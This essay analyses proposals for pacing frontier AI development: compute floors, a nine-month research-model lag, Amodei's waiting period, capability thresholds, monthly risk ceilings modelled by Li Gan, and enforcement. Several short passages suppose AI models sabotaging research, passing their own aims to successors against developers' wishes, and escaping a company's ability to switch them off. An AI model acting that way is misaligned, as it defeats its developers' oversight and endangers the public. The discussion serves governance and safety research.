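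The safety floor would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability. The government would raise it towards 25% once the rules were producing useful safety work. This caution seems sensible, because publication gives the results to everybody, including foreign companies not subject to any American floor, and so removes Birch's advantage.

### Doing AI research with older models

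The alternative to compute floors is a research-model lag, which bars companies from using a model for AI research until a set time after its training ends. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months. Companies could train with as much compute as they liked and sell the new model immediately, but their own researchers would have to use older models.

The rule targets a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one, which then helps even more. Suppose Birch's current model is already old enough to use, building the next model with its help takes six months, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The table compares no limit, the two compute floors (which reduce speed to 45%) and a nine-month lag.

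| Time needed for | No limit | Compute floors | Nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st new model | 6 months | 13.4 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 3 months | 6.7 months | 6 months |
| 3rd | 1.5 months | 3.4 months | 4.5 months |
| 4th | 0.75 months | 1.7 months | 3 months |
| All four | 11.25 months | 25.2 months | 19.5 months |

The floors slow every step by the same proportion, so most of the extra time comes at the start. The lag adds no time at first, but it makes the fourth model take four times as long as it would with no limit. These figures are invented, but they follow the same pattern as the AI Futures Project's modelling, in which the lag allowed faster progress than the floors at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. The group prefers the extra time to come late because the models will then be more dangerous and also more useful for safety research.

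The lag slows development much less if AI speeds up research only a little. If each model speeds up research by only 10%, four new models take 21 months with no limit and 23 with the lag, but 47 with the floors. The AI Futures Project hopes this will make the lag acceptable to people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development, since the lag would cause little delay if they are right.

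The lag also delays when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage research or to give its successor its own aims instead of its developer's. And it lets the public use a model months before the model starts building its successor, so outsiders have a chance to find faults the company missed.

A fixed capability cap would instead let companies use any model for AI research, however new, as long as it scored below a certain level. If the cap never rose, AI's contribution to research would stop growing, whereas under a lag it would keep growing, nine months behind. The AI Futures Project thinks one country could impose a permanent cap only at a fairly high level.

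A model's age is easy to check, but an age limit restricts only the model. Goemans, Altman, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued that governance based on models becomes less effective as more progress comes from "non-model gains", improvements that don't depend on a better base model. Birch could give a nine-month-old model better software, or let it reason for longer, and get much of the help a newer model would have provided. A cap on measured capability could catch this if the regulator tested the model together with its current software.

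Someone also has to decide what counts as AI research. An engineer who asks a model to speed up a database may be helping a customer or preparing the next training run. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make such judgements. It would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to exploit.

### Amodei's outline of November 2026

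A research-model lag is also the most specific part of the legislation that Amodei outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). His five principles for a federal law would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. They would also put a speed limit on AI that improves itself and pace frontier development as a whole.

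The risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That would close the gap in the European rules that the attack on Hugging Face exposed. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, mainly for biological and cyber dangers, loss of control and threats to national security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that the regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

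The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to improve later ones, which would give people time to study the model first. In an essay summary, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The principle on pacing goes further by allowing the government to stop a company from training or deploying a model whose capabilities had passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards. This comes closer to a budget on capability itself, although a company could still build and deploy more capable models if it improved its safeguards to match. The outline does not specify the thresholds, and the rule's effect depends almost entirely on them.

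InfoCom also reports that states could impose stricter rules than the federal law, and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed all the rules. A developer could not defend itself in court simply by showing that it had waited 90 days.

Anthropic is trying a wait of its own, but only for 14 days. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November until January at the earliest, to protect the model better and work on its alignment. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects continued, which recovered some of the lost time.

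In the example with four new models, a 14-day wait delays the fourth by about three weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by about three to four months, compared with eight months for the nine-month lag. A short wait makes less difference than its length suggests, because the company can keep working with the previous model while it waits.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI would need six more generations once self-improvement took off, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks at most. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, made a similar complaint about the longer wait, saying that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). Amodei had already argued that even a limited delay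 keeps a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own delay.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about how long safety research needs. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement with China. If China refused, he would resume development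 as slowly as possible without letting the United States fall behind.

If Lifland is right that many years are needed, a three-month wait is too short and Amodei's speed limit is too weak for its purpose. If Amodei is right, a series of waits might provide a useful part of the time he wants. Nobody can settle the question now, because the answer depends on safety methods that researchers haven't yet found.

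Two other researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, objected to judging models case by case. They argued that scientists don't know how to reliably tell what a model might do later, so official approval could reassure the public while companies kept taking the same risks. This objection applies to the power to block unsafe models, but it has less force against the wait, which takes effect whether or not a test finds anything wrong.

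Anthropic's lobbying has also made some people doubt that it wants such a law. In October it was promoting a much narrower bill, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Under that bill, the Commerce Department could seek to stop a release only if the model risked $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries, and would first have to convince a federal judge. No other agency could order a halt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agreed with many of Amodei's ideas, told critics to judge the company by its support for actual bills. Amodei has promised to make a law on the five principles one of his top priorities, and Congress could test that promise by drafting such a law.

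### Preparing first, setting thresholds, or banning

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, prioritizes preparation. It recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials and frontier companies directly. The office would write guidelines for managing the risks of rapid gains in capability. IFP also recommends better intelligence on foreign AI and faster work on verification technology, and it wants the government's strategy to speed up defensive and commercial uses of AI.

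These measures would be cheap, since the $84 million is only a little more than Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate for renting the chips for one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They would be useful whether or not the government later imposed a limit, and the country would lose almost nothing if AI research accelerated less than people fear.

If limits depend on later evidence, that evidence may arrive too late. The AI Futures Project wants aggressive pacing to begin around when AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. It warns that models may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees they have reached this one. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin today, but all favour an immediate trial of moderate limits. They suggest a safety floor of 5 to 20%, because the publication rules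 need practice. Such trials could easily run alongside IFP's preparations.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, proposed restricting capability more directly, through limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed that of people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and OpenAI would base the first threshold on how well people can monitor the model.

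OpenAI wants to define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity is precise and can be calculated without a human marker, but companies would have to use the same hidden text and divide it into fragments in a comparable way. It also captures little of what a model has learned by attempting tasks, or of improvements to the software around it. For this or similar reasons, OpenAI would also use other evaluations, which bring back the disputes over set-ups and cheating.

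The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September, would go much further by permanently outlawing AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams. Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, Tom's Hardware reported.

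A permanent ban is a capability budget that eventually reaches zero. It avoids a yearly argument over how much progress to allow, but it has to define which capabilities are banned. Models already outperform people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others, so a prosecutor would need to know which tasks count and how large the advantage must be. The pause would also last until Congress passed comprehensive rules, which could take a few months or many years. A nine-month lag has a predictable effect on a company's plans and can stay in force while Congress debates.

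The ban has an advantage if the danger comes from a capability that no safeguard can contain, because slower progress would then only postpone the disaster. Amodei's outline and OpenAI's thresholds both assume that safeguards can eventually become good enough, but the bill does not assume this about superintelligence.

### Should companies be able to trade their budgets?

The AI Futures Project's list of possible instruments includes taxes and subsidies but not trading. Trading would save companies money. If Alder expects little from its five units of capability research and Birch expects a great deal from them, both gain if Birch buys those units.

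Without the spillover from safety work, each company starts at 32% of its unrestricted speed. After the sale, Birch has ten units and runs at 45%, while Alder stops. The two companies together make less progress than before, because each extra unit of compute at one company adds less progress than the last. But the most capable model advances about 41% faster. If the budget is meant to delay that model, the trade defeats that purpose, even though total research compute hasn't changed.

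Trading waiting time would do more damage. Suppose Alder agrees to wait 18 months so that Birch can skip its wait. The average wait is still nine months, but Birch now follows the "no limit" column, where its fourth model takes only about three weeks. Trading capability points would have a similar effect. With limits of 12 points each, both companies' models could handle tasks about five times as long after a year, by Epoch's rough conversion. If Birch bought Alder's 12 points and used all 24, its model could handle tasks about 28 times as long.

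If companies can save unused budget, one that used none of its 12 points a year for two years could release 36 points of progress in the third, just as it could use saved training permits for one enormous run. If the budget is meant to give people time to adapt, unused points should therefore expire each year.

Trade makes more sense for the safety floor, because everyone can use published safety research no matter which company did it. If Alder has better safety researchers, Birch could pay it to do 15 of Birch's 25 units of safety work. Birch would then have to use the 15 freed units to serve customers, since otherwise the trade would let it raise its capability research from 5 units to 20. Birch would also need to keep enough safety work in-house to study and monitor its own models, which Alder can't do for it.

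### Cartels, incumbents and slowing down alone

If Alder and Birch privately agreed to limit their research, they would face the antitrust risk that Holland & Knight described. In his September essay, Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A limit set by law largely removes this problem, because the companies would be following a government requirement rather than a private agreement.

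The economic problem remains, because a limit on research can benefit companies at the public's expense. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on research and their gains cancel out, so neither wins customers from the other. If a law halves that spending, each keeps its customers and saves $5 billion a year, while the public waits longer for better models. Companies could therefore support a budget for reasons unrelated to safety. The 70% floor partly counteracts this because it makes them sell more of what they already have, whereas a cartel usually sells less to keep prices high. The government would also have to make sure that talks about research limits did not become talks about prices.

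Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" let those companies write the rules and keep others out. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complained that Amodei said nothing about controlling the officials who would control AI.

Whether a budget protects incumbents depends on its design. If each company may raise its capability score by at most 12 points a year, a leader at 150 can reach 162 but a newcomer at 130 can reach only 142, so the newcomer cannot catch up while the leader uses its full allowance. A common ceiling of 162 would let it catch up. Limiting research to the same percentage of every company's compute also favours large companies. With a 5% limit, a company with 100 units of compute can use five for research, while one with ten units can use only half a unit. Exempting companies well behind the frontier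 would help newcomers, but each would have to come under the rules before it overtook the leaders.

Le Pogam's worry about officials applies more to some budgets than to others. Officials with the power to block models that lack good enough safeguards could favour some companies. A 70% floor is the same for everyone, so a government can't easily use it to punish one company. The AI Futures Project adds that an official who ignores a clear breach is easier to catch than one who makes a biased judgement about risk.

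A further objection is that no law is needed because any company can slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed for six weeks and OpenAI did when it paused in September. But OpenAI said that its pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can delay that long once or twice, but if it always waited, it would lose the frontier to whichever rival waited least.

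Outsiders also can't tell how large a voluntary delay is. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume. Anthropic also draws the line between capability research, which has to wait 14 days, and safety research, which doesn't. A legal waiting period would need the same distinction, but the company that benefits from a loose interpretation would no longer make the final decision.

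## Monthly risk ceilings

A compute floor or a waiting period slows research whether or not that research is dangerous. The AI Futures Project's best guess is therefore that the ideal rule would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would keep each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe below, for example, 1% per month.

Several assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees. They would estimate its risk for a stated future period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. Suppose three assessors put Birch's risk next month at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%. With equal weights the average is 1.2%, which is above the ceiling, so Birch has to change its plans. If the first two assessors count for 40% each and the third for 20%, the average is 0.84% and Birch can go ahead.

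The assessors also have to agree on what counts as an AI takeover, which would probably happen in steps. The AI Futures Project's possible cut-off points range from a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre to the deaths of more than a billion people. An early cut-off is vaguer and harder to agree on, but by the time a late one is reached, governments may have lost the power to intervene. Assessors would also have almost no earlier work to build on, since the METR risk report that the group cites as a precedent contains no numerical estimates of risk.

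### Where the 1% comes from

The figure comes from a worked example with illustrative numbers. The example covers a takeoff period from AI that fully automates software engineering, which the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder, to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Risk ceilings reduce that chance to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The group concludes that each of the example's three frontier companies would incur an average risk of roughly 1% per month.

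It doesn't show the calculation, but the result is easy to reconstruct. If three companies each run a 1% risk of catastrophe a month, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a month is about 97%. Over 17 months, that chance falls to 0.97¹⁷, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of catastrophe.

Economists usually express this kind of risk as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up across months and companies, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Three companies at 1% per month each reach a total hazard of 0.51 in 17 months, which gives a probability of 40%.

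But the ceiling is supposed to slow companies down, so they might take longer than that. If the same three companies took 30 months, the total hazard would be 0.90 and the probability 59%. Keeping the probability to 40% would require an average of about 0.57% per company per month. The number of companies matters just as much, because six companies at 1% each would reach a total hazard of 0.51 in eight and a half months. A government that wants to limit the total should therefore set a ceiling for the whole industry and divide it among the companies.

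Even 1% is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project notes that US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It still thinks 1% might be extremely hard to achieve, because a company would need plans for surprises such as a training run that produces a far more capable model than expected.

### What a ceiling rewards, and how it could fail

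Suppose Birch can build its next model using one of two methods. The first produces a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. The second produces a model whose reasoning people can read, but takes ten times as much compute. If a compute floor leaves Birch little compute for research, it has a strong reason to choose the first method. Under a risk ceiling, the second method may let Birch advance further because it lowers Birch's assessed risk.

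A ceiling can also reward measures that have little to do with speed. Birch could pay for closer monitoring of its internal models, or give a named person the authority to switch one off. If Birch catches a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, the urgent step is to stop using that model, and a compute floor doesn't require this.

Unlike fixed compute shares, a monthly risk ceiling should also slow companies the most near the end of the process, when the AI Futures Project wants the extra time.

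The group objects to the ceiling mainly because it relies on competent assessors existing and resisting pressure from companies or a hostile government to bias their estimates. The group also warns that a badly run ceiling could displace simpler rules that are harder to game.

Errors in the estimates carry over into the total risk. If assessors detect only half of the true risk, three companies assessed at 1% a month each actually pose a 2% risk each. The chance of a catastrophe within 17 months is then 64% instead of 40%.

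A monthly limit also gives a company little reason to do alignment research that would take two years to reduce risk, because that research won't lower next month's estimate. The estimate may also leave out harm that comes through other companies, for example when a competitor steals or copies the model.

### A ceiling with a deadline

A government that fears a foreign rival wants to limit delay as well as risk. To examine whether it can do both, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026). At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%.

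Total compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of research compute, and the models at the end of the takeoff period do research ten times as fast as those at the start. Progress therefore accelerates so much that the company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three of the 18 months. Three-quarters of the danger falls in that period.

Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of operating a model, from step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. State hazard builds up with every month the model is in use. Suppose operating a model carries a hazard of 0.01 a month and moving to the next one adds 0.05. A company that moves on after three months incurs 0.08 in total, while one that waits six months incurs 0.11. The longer wait adds 0.03, so it is worthwhile only if the company learns enough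 in the extra time to make up for that.

Safety research provides that learning. In the model, its findings reduce both hazards for every later model:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Each additional 0.69 of safety knowledge halves the hazard. The main unknown is the productivity of safety research, which Gan defines as how much knowledge a month of research produces. Nobody has measured this, so Gan derived a value from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan treated the fall from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share. At this "fitted" productivity, a month of safety research with 5% of compute reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

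The deadline allows each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed, which is how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up. Gan then set the ceiling so that a company slowing down just enough to obey it would use the full 12 months. This gives a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies.

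### Why safety research has to be productive enough

Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate a catastrophe would happen after 11 days on average. The hazard has to fall 57-fold to meet the ceiling, which takes 5.8 halvings.

In Gan's model, moving all compute into safety research would increase the safety share 20-fold but make learning only 2.74 times as fast, because half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. At the fitted productivity, each halving would then take just under three months, so 5.8 halvings would take at least 17.2 months.

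The company has 30 months, the 18 it would have taken anyway plus the 12 the deadline allows. If safety research has half its fitted productivity, the halvings take 34.4 months and the company can't keep both promises. To keep both, it needs productivity of at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. Below that, no pause or change in the order of research will let it keep both.

Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that the company spends all its compute on safety research for all 30 months, which would leave none for building the final model.

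### Learning first and developing later

Gan found a plan that comes fairly close to this minimum. For a year, the company puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't improve its models, while its total compute quadruples. It can then repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the other seven-eighths for safety research. It reaches every level of capability exactly 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

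With this plan, which Gan calls learn-then-replay, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. That threshold is 21% above the theoretical minimum of 0.57, mainly because the company also has to control the step hazard while it advances. Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

At the fitted productivity, the learn-then-replay plan leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At a lower productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk.

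Customers would receive nothing for 30 months. They would lose all the value of the first two years of services, but only 13% of the value of five years of services. The five-year percentage is low because Gan assumes that services become far more valuable once the final model exists. That 13% is worth about 1.8 times as much as the first two years of services at full speed.

The company would also have no revenue from customers during those 30 months. Gan assumes the company's compute keeps doubling every six months regardless, so investors or the government would have to pay for the chips.

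With better evidence about productivity, customers would lose fewer services under the plan. If the government could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the company could learn for 7.5 months and then give 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of services over five years, but still about half of those in the first two years. The remaining risk would be 8%.

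A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), considers a milder plan that delays no model, in which Gan takes extra safety compute only from customers, mostly early in the takeoff period. Customers lose 11.5% of their services during that period, and the risk falls from 75% to 51%.

The ceiling model favors an early pause, which conflicts with the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start, with the research compute moved to safety, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Later pauses reduce the risk less because part of the danger has already passed and waiting with a stronger model is riskier. A pause that starts after month 16.7 increases the risk.

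Better models could make later safety research more productive, as the AI Futures Project expects, but an immediate pause is still best even if productivity triples by the end of the takeoff period. The best time to start becomes month 9.2 only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for the final models. Waiting until then lowers the risk only slightly, to 27% from 30% for an immediate pause. The case for slowing late therefore depends heavily on how much of today's safety research will still apply to much stronger systems.

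### Fixed dates or fixed risk

Gan also compared the ceiling with five rules that control compute or the choice of research model. The compute floors rule reserves 25% of compute for safety and most of the rest for customers, while the safety floor only moves compute from customers to safety. Two rules are pauses, one of which gives the freed research compute to safety and the other gives all compute to customers. The fifth rule is a research-model lag. The safety floor uses no delay, and the other four rules each use a year of delay.

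| Rule | Risk of catastrophe, down from 75% | Change in risk across ten versions of the model | Change if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 16% | 15 to 71 points lower | 5 points higher |
| Pause, research compute to safety | 20% | 21 to 68 points lower | 5 points lower |
| Safety floor | 46% | 7 to 44 points lower | No change |
| Pause, all compute to customers | 63% | 6 to 17 points lower | 4 points lower |
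| Risk ceiling | 65% | From 24 points higher to 74 lower | Development stalls |
| Research-model lag | 68% | From 12 points higher to 36 lower | 17 points higher |

The ten versions vary, for example, how productive safety research is and whether its findings carry over to stronger models.

The ceiling does surprisingly badly in the basic scenario because the company reacts to it so late. The company runs at full speed until the hazard reaches the ceiling in month 13, accumulating a total hazard of 0.20. It then stays at the ceiling for about 17 months, which adds another 0.83. Together these give a risk of just under 65%.

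Learn-then-replay meets the same ceiling and leaves a 2% risk at the same productivity. The difference comes entirely from how the company complies, and the ceiling gives it no reason to start early. Together, the ceiling and the deadline guarantee only that the risk is below about 77%. Gan suggests that a budget for total hazard would limit the probability directly. A company with such a budget would benefit from early safety research, because every later month would use up less of the budget.

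If safety research is half as productive as expected, the compute floors still cause exactly a year of delay, but they reduce risk by less. The ceiling causes 25 months of delay in that case, and 52 months if research is a quarter as productive as expected. Gan compares this to Weitzman's choice between fixing a price and fixing a quantity. Rules on compute fix the dates but leave the risk uncertain, and a ceiling on the monthly hazard does the reverse.

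At half the fitted productivity, the ceiling raises the total risk from 75% to 82%, because even a low hazard adds up over a very long delay. This result depends on Gan's choice to keep the full-speed risk at 75% regardless of how productive safety research is. If weaker research also makes full speed more dangerous, the ceiling lowers the risk from 94% to 88%. The ceiling misses the 12-month deadline in both cases.

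The last column of the table shows the effect of delay without any learning. In that case, compute floors raise the risk because the company operates each model for longer. An early pause lowers the risk slightly, because compute accumulates during the pause and the company later gets through the dangerous levels faster. This assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous however quickly it happens. If rapid catching up is dangerous, an early pause could do harm.

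### How long a rival would need

The 12-month deadline is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The group puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but expects catching up to take longer because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and algorithms and would have less and less to copy.

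In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan worked out what that estimate implies. In the calculation, the rival advances through its own research and by closing a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the lead is six months and catching up takes 12, about 80% of the rival's initial progress must come from copying. A four-month lead would imply 94%, and an eight-month lead 58%. Gan inferred these shares from the group's estimate, so they don't confirm it.

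A rival that started six months behind the leader, with equal compute and no copying, would catch up in 4.4 months. The company under the ceiling would then have 22.4 months instead of 30, and the minimum productivity would rise from 0.57 to 0.77 times the fitted value.

A rival also needs less time to catch up as its compute grows. If both countries paused and the rival secretly restarted after one year, it would catch up in 8.6 months. If it restarted after two years, it would need only 5.7 months. Monitoring would therefore have to detect a restart faster the longer the agreement lasted. Using invented values for what each country gains from cooperating, Gan finds that both would be willing to pay for enough monitoring for about 19 months, or nearly 32 months if monitoring cost half as much.

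Treating the rival as a fixed deadline also hides the danger that slowing the leader can increase the world's risk. When the rival races and can cause a catastrophe itself, the ceiling still lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, but it raises the world's risk from 80% to 97%. The research-model lag raises the world's risk to 87%. Both rules slow the leader near the end, which lets a less careful rival catch up when models are most dangerous. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly and reduce the world's risk to 41%.

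These figures depend on when the danger ends. Gan's main assumption is that the first country to finish removes the threat from both programmes, perhaps by using its AI defensively. On that assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 7% risk. If the danger continues until both countries finish, the same pause leaves a 79% risk.

### Companies that race each other

The ceiling model also treats the whole domestic industry as one company. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead models three companies that compete for a commercial prize. Each gains from arriving first but accounts for only part of the danger it creates. When they race, they complete the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% risk, compared with 69 months and a 4% risk under a common limit on research chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

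The 18 months are an input, since Gan set the strength of competition so that companies would choose to race that fast. The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety without limiting its speed lowers the risk only to 54%. The White House Accord also doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in this model.

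The economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reached a similar conclusion about competition in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts resources towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. A ceiling that binds every company would counter this pressure, but the assessors would face three or more companies that each wanted a slightly lower risk estimate.

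### Which results survive other numbers

Gan's findings come from single-author working papers, and their most important inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements. The percentages follow from those judgements if Gan's model is right, but nobody has tested the model against data. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports checking all of Claude's output.

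If the final models would be too dangerous without further safety research, a government can promise both a ceiling and a deadline only if it can rule out the possibility that this research will be very unproductive. This conclusion doesn't depend on the scenario's numbers. Otherwise, the government can relax the ceiling or the deadline, but it can't remove the conflict by writing the rule more cleverly.

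Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the risk of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. When Gan reran the scenario with a full-speed risk of 25%, 10% or 5%, the productivity limits stayed at 0.57 and 0.69, but Gan also tightened the ceiling in proportion, to about 1% a month for the whole industry in the 25% case. If the government kept the original 4.9% ceiling in that case, the hazard would have to fall only 12-fold. By the same formula, this would take 10.5 months, and a productivity of 0.35 might be enough.

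With a takeoff period of 36 months instead of 18, the two limits fall to 0.50 and 0.59, and almost all of the comparisons between rules come out the same way. But under learn-then-replay, customers go without services for four of the five years and lose 43% of the total value instead of 13%.

The plan depends most on the assumption that early safety research keeps protecting later models. If half of that knowledge is lost, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07, slightly more than the fitted value. The theoretical minimum is then 0.49, and nobody knows whether a government could keep both promises at productivities between 0.49 and 1.07.

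Compute floors and the pause with safety research lower the risk in all ten versions of the single-company model. The ceiling raises the risk in four of them when applied to the reactive company that Gan simulated. The comparison is also biased in the ceiling's favor, because Gan assumes that assessors observe the hazard exactly. Real assessors would have no past catastrophes to check their estimates against.

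## Enforcing compute and capability rules

Inspectors can't observe risk directly, so they rely on documents, chips, power meters, computer logs and employees. Mandates, compute permits and capability budgets each require them to find out something different.

| Instrument | What the inspector has to find out | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Whether the company did what the rule requires | Safety plans, test records, incident logs, staff interviews |
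| Training permit | How much compute each run used | Chip counts, power use, cloud bills, training logs |
| Compute floor | What the company used its chips for | Job records, customers' identities, network traffic |
| Research-model lag | Which model helped with AI research | Dates when training ended, logs of how staff used each model |
| Risk ceiling | How likely a catastrophe is | All of the above, plus the assessor's judgement |

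Outsiders can partly check whether a company is complying with its training permit. The largest AI clusters have more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so a company can't easily hide one. But from outside, a chip serving customers looks much the same as one running an experiment. Enforcing a compute floor or a research-model lag therefore requires inspectors inside the company.

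Under any rule on compute, inspectors have to check that a company's declared chips do what it claims, and also look for chips it hasn't declared. The company's records help only with the declared chips.

### When breaking a rule pays

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

A company with a turnover of $50 billion would face a maximum EU fine of 3%, or $1.5 billion. If inspectors have a 25% chance of catching a violation, the expected fine is $375 million. That is enough to enforce a rule that costs $300 million to obey, but not one that costs $600 million. To enforce the more expensive rule, the government would need to raise either the chance of detection to 40% or the penalty to $2.4 billion.

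Limits on research could cost far more than that. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements commit the company for years. If a rule made 1% of that capacity useless, Anthropic would lose about $5 billion.

Improving detection may be easier than raising the fine. Suppose 20 engineers know about a forbidden training run, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%, and the expected fine rises to $960 million. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough to verify compute floors if penalties were harsh, although it would prefer auditors as well.

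Governments also have stronger sanctions than fines. The company in the example takes in $1.5 billion every 11 days, so an order to stop selling its models worldwide would soon cost it more revenue than the maximum fine. The US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable in 2026 and allowed it back only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that when the government justified suspending an Anthropic model, it cited a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. A law that permits such orders should require published reasons and a quick appeal, because officials could otherwise use the orders against companies they dislike.

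*Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to throttle or shut down a model. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train and allows fines of up to $20 million a day. It exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke or attack a model, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

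A government could also cut off a company's supply of new chips. This might be the harshest sanction for a frontier developer, because the developer could fall behind its rivals within months.

A severe sanction deters a company only if the company expects the government to use it. The government may hesitate to shut down a model because doing so would also harm the hospitals and businesses that rely on it. Suppose a shutdown would cost the company $20 billion, but the government would order one in only a tenth of proven cases. At a 25% chance of detection, the shutdown's expected cost is $500 million, not much more than the expected cost of $375 million from a fine that always follows detection.

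### Evaluators inside the companies

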